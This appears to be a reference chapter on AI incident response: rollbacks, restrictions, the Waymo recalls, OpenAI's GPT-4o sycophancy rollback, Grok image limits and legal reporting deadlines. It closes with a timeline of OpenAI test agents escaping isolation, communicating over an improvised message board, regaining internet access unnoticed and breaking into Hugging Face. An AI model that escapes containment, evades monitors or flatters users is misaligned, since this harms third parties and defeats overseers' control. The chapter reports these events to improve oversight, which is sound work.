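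O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method of retraining, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A cleverly worded request may still draw them out.

Operators can combine the measures. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer raises its limit on prompts per hour, making autonomous agents much more useful. Some users then use the agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services, and spends several months tracking down the culprits before lifting the limit again.

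All five kinds assume that the developer still controls the model. If the model runs on other people's machines, the developer has to recall it, which means getting those people to update, return or delete it. A recall can range from a small correction to full withdrawal, and the danger behind it also varies. The FDA, for example, sorts recalls into three classes by how serious the danger is.

### What a rollback can restore

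O'Brien and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier model as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose the service, although rollback isn't one of the five kinds. An operator can roll back several parts of an AI system separately, and each rollback fixes only faults in the part it replaces.

Rolling back a model means replacing its weights with those of an earlier version. This removes every change since that version, so it can work even if nobody knows which change caused the fault. It also removes the improvements and security fixes made since then. The operator must still have the old version, and moving millions of users onto it takes hours.

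A system prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Because it is text, an operator can restore an earlier version in minutes. Restoring it fully repairs a fault that a new prompt caused, such as the limit on answer length that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026. If the fault comes from training, a different prompt may only partly suppress it.

A configuration covers the settings around the model, such as its permissions, spending limits and filters. Restoring an old configuration is also fast, but it has to work with the software now running. Knight Capital's failed rollback had a similar problem, because it sent new orders to old code. An old configuration may also bring back a permission that someone removed for good reason.

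A data store holds the documents, records and saved memories that the system reads and writes. Restoring an earlier copy removes every entry made since that copy, whether false or correct. Suppose an agent has added 200 false entries to a customer database since midnight, while staff have added 4,800 correct ones. Restoring the midnight copy would remove all 5,000. If the logs record who wrote each entry, it is better to delete only the agent's entries. The operator also has to restore the right part of the system, because rolling back the model does not remove a malicious instruction from the agent's saved memory.

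A rollback doesn't undo the effects a system has already had on people and other systems. Suppose the insurer updates the model behind its claims agent on Monday morning, discovers on Wednesday morning that the new version misreads policies, and restores the old one within the hour. The agent then handles new claims correctly, but over the previous two days it sent 600 emails, rejected 150 claims, gave 40 customers' files to an outside assessor who shouldn't have had them, and merged a faulty change into the code of the insurer's website.

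Each of these needs separate work. The insurer can send corrections, but it can't take back the emails, and some customers may already have acted on the originals. Engineers can reverse the code change, but not its effects on people who used the website while it was live. The assessor can delete the files if asked, but may already have read or copied them. The 150 rejected claims stay rejected until someone reopens them, and a customer who has cancelled an operation because of a rejection needs a phone call that day.

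To do this work, the insurer has to know which model version produced each email and decision, so an operator should record the version with every action. Otherwise it may have to recheck months of decisions to find two days of mistakes.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI used both a prompt change and a model rollback in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

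| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Some users had the update for about five days. The prompt change reduced much of the harm roughly a day and a half before the rollback finished. OpenAI deliberately rolled the update back slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

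The full rollback was a sensible second step because the cause was unclear. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to produce the sycophancy. Removing a single change might not have fixed the problem, whereas the previous version had been in use only days earlier. The rollback also undid the rest of the update, including changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it more recent information.

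Delaying the launch would have prevented more harm than a faster rollback. Some expert testers had said beforehand the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because test users liked it. OpenAI would have lost little by keeping the old version for another week, and it would not have needed a rollback.

Rolling back the GPT‑4o update couldn't change what people had already done on the model's advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. If the update led one in a million of them to quit a job or stop a treatment, that would be 500 people, and most would probably not connect their decision with the update.

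### Restrictions on Grok in stages

In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users on the social network X could ask it to put someone from a photo into a bikini. xAI kept the system running and restricted it in two stages.

By 9 January, X had limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, whom it could identify. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called this "insulting" and "not effective". Subscribers could still make the images, and according to the technology site TechSpot, people who didn't pay could still make them in the separate Grok app. The app didn't post its images publicly, which may have limited their spread, but its users could still share them.

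The second stage came on 14 January, when X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* quotes the announcement. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, DW reported. According to TechSpot, reports soon followed that users could easily get around the new restriction.

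Nolan reported that, before the first stage, researchers had found Grok producing thousands of these images an hour. At 2,000 an hour, it would have made 48,000 a day. Over the five days between the first and second stages, it would have made 240,000 if the first stage had made no difference, or 24,000 if that stage had cut the rate by 90%. These figures are only illustrations, because the rate after 9 January is unknown.

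The first stage limited users, although the harm came from a feature. Thousands of images an hour suggest that many ordinary users were making them, and limiting users would have made more sense if a few anonymous people had been responsible. Turning off all editing of uploaded photos would have been a better first step. It would not have required software that could tell a real person from a drawing or a bikini from a dress, and users would have lost little more than entertainment while engineers built a narrower restriction. With each extra day, users created more images that the people in them may never be able to remove from the internet.

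Neither restriction deleted the existing images, so the people pictured still had to request their removal.

### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recalled its whole driverless fleet several times through software updates, which count as recalls under US law when they correct a safety defect. Waymo owns its vehicles, so it can update or restrict them all itself, whereas a company that sells its product has to reach every buyer.

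Six recalls from 2025 and 2026 show how much longer a repair can take than a restriction:

| Problem | Vehicles | First known event | First restriction | Repair on all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | None listed | 26 December 2024, after about 25 months |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025, after 56 days |
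| Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April | 29 June 2026, after 79 days |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 1 October 2026 or soon after | Mid-November 2026 | Still in development in late November 2026 |
| Misreading police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Not given | None reported | 6 November 2026 |

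The first row is from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), one of the filings that carmakers must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo finished that repair more than four months before it filed the recall, so the date of a recall can be a poor guide to when the danger ended. At least 16 collisions happened before or during the repair, but none injured anyone.

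The flood recall is the fastest example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but drove in. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not improve their ability to recognise it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists the change as an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles.

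Waymo was slower with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. The behaviour first appeared in a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. Authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November. No car hit anyone in these events.

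Rolling back to the previous release might have ended this behaviour earlier, since the fault began with an update, but it could also have brought back problems that the update had fixed. A narrower option was to keep the cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Austin's school district requested this after documenting 19 violations. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* on 24 November whether it had done so or planned to. According to CBT News, the district said that Waymo refused.

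Even a car that is safer than human drivers on average may be worth restricting in the one situation where it has a known fault and could kill a child. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a pause sends passengers into human-driven cars, more people could be hurt. That risk is a much stronger argument against a full shutdown than against a pause of a few hours on school days.

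The repair may not have worked, either. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it was adequate, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said every vehicle had received it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The 56 days in the table are therefore the time to a first repair, which may not have ended the problem.

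Waymo's freeway problems also returned after it lifted restrictions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

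*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and no finished repair.

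The freeway restriction was a good choice each time, because it removed the dangerous situation and left city trips running. Waymo had difficulty deciding when to lift it. After Phoenix, its measures addressed missed signs, but the Bay Area cars made a different mistake. A company should base the conditions for lifting a restriction on the harm it wants to prevent, which here was driving at speed among road workers, and test many ways that could happen.

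### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all five kinds of correction. These corrections work because every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it, filter the answer or turn the model off. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer and retrain it to answer questions that the developer taught it to refuse. A corrected version replaces the old one only for users who choose to install it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because the restrictions largely can't be enforced on them.

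Some measures still help:

- Hosting sites can remove the files, which makes them harder for casual users to find.
- The developer can publish a notice that describes the danger and asks users to delete the model or install a safer version. Honest businesses may comply, but the people most likely to misuse the model have the least reason to.
- The developer can help likely victims protect themselves, for instance by giving software companies early warning of flaws that the model can find, or banks examples of the fraud it can produce.

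In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to break through the safeguards of a competitor's model. The competitor withdraws its model, obtains a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better defences before restoring access. The competitor can't stop the attacks, but it can make them less effective. Adapting in this way takes time, and it helps only those who know they are targets and have the means to do it.

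The developer can therefore contain the model only until it publishes the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that tests have missed, and that criminals would use it to do $1 million of harm a day. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can find and stop the misuse after ten days, limiting the harm to $10 million. If it has published the weights, the harm continues until victims have better defences, perhaps 300 days later, and reaches $300 million. The expected harm is $500,000 if the developer keeps the weights and $15 million if it publishes them.

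The developer could also run the model on its own servers for six months before publishing it. Suppose that, if the dangerous ability exists, this trial has a four in five chance of revealing it, after $10 million of harm, and that the developer would then keep the weights private. The expected harm falls to $3.4 million, of which $400,000 comes from cases where the trial reveals the ability and $3 million from cases where it doesn't. Waiting is worthwhile if the six-month delay costs society less than about $11.6 million in lost benefits.

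Those benefits can be large. Researchers can study a published model directly, and a hospital or small company can run its own copy without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. That dependability comes from the same feature that makes a dangerous open model impossible to recall. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for models that may have new dangerous abilities, and weak for models that can do only what older published models already can.

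### Harm from taking a system away

Withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it, even though they did nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown is more likely than a narrow restriction to break customers' applications, and that these failures could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries.

The harm from withdrawing a model tends to grow with time, as more products come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. A company may hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built into their services, especially if its customers could move to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest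 that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to counter the pressure to keep such a model available.

Individuals can depend on a model too. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Suddenly losing access to a chatbot could be dangerous for someone who has been discussing suicidal thoughts with it, so the operator should at least leave a page that directs people to human help.

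A fallback can replace some of what users lose. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into contracts, along with the developer's right to restrict the model. An earlier model is often the easiest choice, but it may have the same fault and have to be withdrawn too. Human staff don't share the fault but may be too few. If an AI system answers 1,000 emergency calls an hour and the remaining staff can answer 100, shutting the system down leaves 900 calls an hour unanswered. For the most dangerous uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

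The developer can also exempt critical users from a restriction. Suppose 300 hospitals use a model to catch dangerous drug combinations, and criminals discover that the same model will explain how to make a poison gas. The hospitals never need that explanation, so leaving their access open adds little risk as long as criminals can't get into their accounts. In the scenario with the leaked model, the competitor considers such an exemption but rejects it because attackers could break into the approved accounts. Exempting the hospitals would also make no sense if the fault were in the drug warnings themselves.

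Returning the system to service gradually limits the damage if the repair has failed. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and its fault caused harm in one of every 10,000. If the operator first reopens it for 1% of conversations, it will handle 10,000 a day. Even if the repair did nothing, there is a 37% chance that none of the first day's conversations will cause harm, so one day without harm is weak evidence that the repair worked. Over three days, that chance falls to about 5%. A failed repair would lead to about three harmful conversations in those three days, compared with 300 if the chatbot had reopened fully.

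Installing a repair gradually protects users from a bad repair, but it is riskier when the faulty system is still running, because some users keep the old fault for longer. Waymo, for example, took 12 days to update its cars for school buses. If the harm could be irreversible, the operator can restrict the unrepaired copies until they are updated.

### Matching the first measure to the harm

The table below is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard. "Fast" means the next serious harm is likely to occur before the team can find the cause. The table assumes that the operator still controls the system and that the measure won't cause greater harm than the incident. Preventing that greater harm may require a fallback or an exemption.

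| Harm | First measure | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and mostly reversible | Cap how often or how much the system can act | A billing agent overcharges thousands of customers an hour | Roll back to a recent version that worked, then refund the customers |
| Fast and mostly irreversible | Remove the harmful feature or permission for everyone, or shut down the system if nobody can isolate the harmful part | An image generator undresses people in photos | Help the people harmed, look for copies and reopen gradually |
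| Slow and mostly reversible | Keep the system running and prepare a tested repair, or roll back if that is cheap | A chatbot's answers become slightly less accurate | Correct the answers that matter most |
| Slow and mostly irreversible | Stop the particular use in which the harm occurs, and set a date for a stronger measure | Robotaxis occasionally enter lanes where people are working | Find every cause before lifting the restriction |

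## Meeting legal reporting deadlines

The law may require a company to report an incident to a public authority, sometimes within a day, while its team is still choosing between a cap, a rollback and a shutdown. These deadlines limit only how long the company may take to report, so it could let a harm continue for two weeks, report it on the fifteenth day and still meet some of them.

### The deadlines

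In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current text. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and its deadlines are in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

In the US, California's SB 53 (reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack) and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. Both laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

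| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts when | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or illegal conduct that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | The authority in the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
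| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
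| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
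| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | Any other critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough for a reasonable belief | New York's Department of Financial Services |

A deployer, meaning a business that uses someone else's AI system, can easily miss the two-day deadline. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A deployer that uses both 24-hour periods has no time left to write the report.

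Probably none of these rules would cover the insurer's leaking chatbot, because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models and a support chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. In the EU, the insurer would still have to report the leak under data protection law, normally within 72 hours.

### What applies in December 2026

SB 53 already applies. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which also sets a 72-hour limit, take effect at the start of 2027. The RAISE Act lets New York's regulators write more detailed rules, so developers will have to check those as well as the statute.

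In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code does, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

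The AI Act's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those sections will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The regulation did not postpone the reporting duty itself, which is in a different chapter, under Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies.

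Some systems may stay outside Article 73 for much longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the rules apply only after its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but a private company could keep using an unchanged hiring model from 2026 without its provider ever having to report an incident under Article 73.

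### Whether the deadlines follow speed, irreversibility or severity

The AI Act sets a two-day reporting limit for severe, irreversible harm to infrastructure and for widespread harm. Deaths have a ten-day limit, although no harm is more permanent, so the Act does not consistently put irreversible harm first. The limit for deaths may be longer because people notice a ruined power station at once, whereas it can take days to find out whether an AI system contributed to a patient's death. Ten days is only the outer limit, and the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to the AI system.

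The 15-day limits in the EU rules and SB 53 depend on severity, as does the RAISE Act's 72-hour limit, because it applies to every critical safety incident however fast the harm is growing. The Code's five-day limit depends on the type of incident. The 24-hour limit in SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on both speed and severity, and it is the only deadline in the table that is shortened because harm is imminent.

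Two invented incidents at companies covered by both the AI Act and SB 53 show how differently the two laws work. In one, a fault spreads between the AI agents that run a phone network. The number of customers without service doubles every 20 minutes, but engineers restore everyone's service that evening. In the other, an AI system at a chemical plant lets a little solvent seep into the groundwater every day for a year, until the water is unusable for decades.

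| Fast deadline | Phone outage: fast and reversible | Groundwater: slow and permanent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2 days | Doesn't apply, because the service comes back | Applies if the pollution seriously disrupts the water supply, since the Commission's draft counts contamination as irreversible |
| SB 53, 24 hours | Applies only if lives are at immediate risk, for example because people can't call an ambulance | Doesn't apply, because no death or serious injury is imminent |

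The AI Act requires a quick report on groundwater that has already been polluted for a year, although one more day would add little to the harm. Reporting quickly still has some value, since an authority can tell people to stop drinking the water. SB 53 is closer to ranking incidents by speed of harm and reversibility because its 24-hour limit depends on whether harm is imminent, but that limit covers only death and physical injury.

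Both laws are poorly suited to thefts of model weights, which can cause fast and permanent harm. The Code allows five days to report a theft, which is long enough for the thief to post the weights publicly and for others to copy them. In California, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer may not have to report it if nobody has been hurt yet.

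Older laws fill part of the gap for infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible, so the phone company would have to report the outage within a day. The Commission's draft would largely let such rules replace Article 73 for AI systems that help run infrastructure, although it isn't entirely consistent on this point. The two-day limit may therefore rarely be the first deadline an infrastructure operator faces.

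### Preserving evidence while stopping the harm

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act can seem to forbid a fast rollback. Until a provider has informed the authority, it may not perform "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, and a rollback alters the system. Suppose that, after an update, an AI system for prioritizing ambulance calls starts ranking heart attacks as low priority. Restoring the old version would protect later callers, but it could erase the settings that would explain the fault.

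The Commission's draft guidance extends the rule to any change that could hinder the authority's assessment, and its examples of alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. This makes it risky for a provider to argue that the rule restricts only investigations and so doesn't apply to a rollback meant purely to stop harm. Article 73 has no express exception for emergencies.

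However, the provider only has to inform the authority and does not need its permission. Article 73(5) also allows an incomplete first report. The ambulance system's provider could act in this order:

1. Stop the system from ranking calls and have human dispatchers take over.
2. Save a snapshot, meaning a copy of the model version, prompt, settings, stored memory and logs.
3. Send the authority a short report that describes the problem, lists what is still unknown and gives notice of the rollback.
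4. Roll back.

Spending 20 minutes on the snapshot and the report would delay the system's return to service but would not prolong the harm. Handing over to the dispatchers is arguably an alteration too, but it is small, and the provider can describe it exactly and reverse it.

Sometimes the team can't stop the harm without altering the system, so the harm continues while they take the snapshot. If the snapshot takes five minutes, fewer than one more person would be exposed on average at the insurer's rate of five an hour, but Knight Capital would have lost about $50 million at the rate it was losing money. In a case like Knight's, the operator should disconnect the system first and copy whatever remains.

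Other rules also accept early, incomplete reports. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later. Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and the response, while the root cause analysis can come later. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the Commission's template should have shown clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so developers should label each report themselves.

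Waiting for a complete account of an incident can greatly delay a report. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government a month later, in an email to a general public inbox. It has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A response plan should therefore include the right contact at each authority and name someone who isn't needed for containment to write the first report.

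Developers also have to retain their snapshots. Those who follow the Code keep their records for at least five years, but Fokou's Chronicle deletes its saved copies after 30 days by default. A snapshot also can't recover what the system has already overwritten, so the Code calls for developers to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident

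In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but commentators disagree about whether EU law required it to.

One argument against a duty to report is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm of certain kinds. Fischer and Presta write that the break-in arguably caused none of them. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers also argue the Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research.

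Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In its draft guidance, the Commission gives some support to a broad duty to report. It notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and it refers developers of general-purpose models to the Code, which explicitly covers cyberattacks.

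The broad reading fits the purpose of reporting better, because regulators can learn of a danger from a test escape before anyone is hurt. But a court might decide that a voluntary code and non-binding guidance are not enough to justify punishing a company. The research exemption is the more serious obstacle, since it could exclude a test regardless of the harm the test caused.

The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI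 n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

The US state laws leave similar doubt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. They also object that a developer may need to investigate to find out whether deception occurred, even though reporting is meant to produce that information.

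Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover more incidents but require less information at first. Where fast reporting would interfere with mitigation, a developer would send a simple notice and give details after resolving the incident or when officials asked.

Until the law is clearer, a developer in doubt should usually report. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of that fine has an expected cost of €600,000, far more than a short report should cost.

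### Legal powers to stop a model

Once an authority receives a report under Article 73, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. Even when a company must report within two days, nine days can pass between the company learning of an incident and the authority acting. If the harm per hour doubled every day, it would be 512 times higher by then.

US lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, it would require developers to have a way to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks.

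Under the simplification law, the EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall them after notifying the national authority concerned. It must also send the company its preliminary findings before formally finding that the company has broken the rules. If the company then ignores an order to correct the problem, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to make full use of the powers over general-purpose models, including removing models from the market.

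These steps protect companies from mistaken orders, but they are too slow for harm that spreads within hours. A kill switch would speed up the shutdown but not the decision to use it. A developer may hesitate over the cost, and an official may be slow to understand the incident or may misuse the power.

A law could limit both delay and misuse by setting different standards of evidence for short and long suspensions. An authority might be allowed to order a 48-hour suspension if it had reason to expect severe, irreversible harm within that time, but need much stronger evidence to extend it. Even a two-day suspension would need the same exemptions and fallbacks as any other shutdown, and it would not stop people from running copies of a model whose weights had already been published.

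## Applying the criteria to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI was internally testing the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and no customer was using them. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI was running it on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute for much of the response, so readers can compare each decision with what the responders knew at the time.

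### What the responders did

All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitor flags network scanning by agents | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they don't need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out the service that supplies their software packages | Responders open a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
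| 6–7 July | No new harm reported | The rebuilt service comes online at 01:16 on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access at 00:06 | None, because no alert reaches the responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who ran the agents | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
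| 19 July | A monitor flags unusual activity at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely and starts rebuilding the affected systems |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI finds one more saved version of the research model's family on 29 July | It locks down the family's weights by 23 July, stops the model's training and use on 25 July, and shuts down the extra version on 29 July |

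OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on the dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the clean-up under 4 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the finished rebuild under 8 July. The technical report dates initial containment to 20 July, although responders had begun stopping runs the evening before. The calculations below use the technical report's timed entries because they are the most precise.

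### Where the time went

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Opening the July security incident to bringing the rebuilt service online | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Rebuilt service to agents regaining internet access | 47 hours |
| Regained access to the first confirmed data from Hugging Face's servers | 77 hours |
| That first data to the agents' last recorded action | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action to OpenAI's alert | 5 days 22 hours |
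| Alert to the first attempt to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

If the incident began when agents regained internet access on 8 July, OpenAI took about 11.5 days to detect it and began stopping it less than six hours later. On that assumption, detection accounts for 98% of the delay, which suggests that OpenAI mainly needed better monitoring.

Counting from late May reveals a second problem, slow notification. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at around the same time. But 40 days later, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A better monitor would not have fixed this, because staff had already seen the behaviour.

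Hugging Face stopped the agents much sooner, although the break-in began on a Saturday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts, but the company didn't raise their priority or connect them soon enough. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

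Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A response team should choose and test such a model before an incident.

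### What the action counts can show

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, which is consistent with the "more than 17,000" in the company's first disclosure on 16 July. According to Hugging Face, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and many of them were preparations on other companies' systems. The average over those 108 hours was about 163 actions an hour. Dividing the total by only the two and a half days that the agents spent inside Hugging Face gives about 290 an hour, which is too high because the total includes those preparations.

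The daily counts reported by noze show how uneven the activity was:

| Date | Actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
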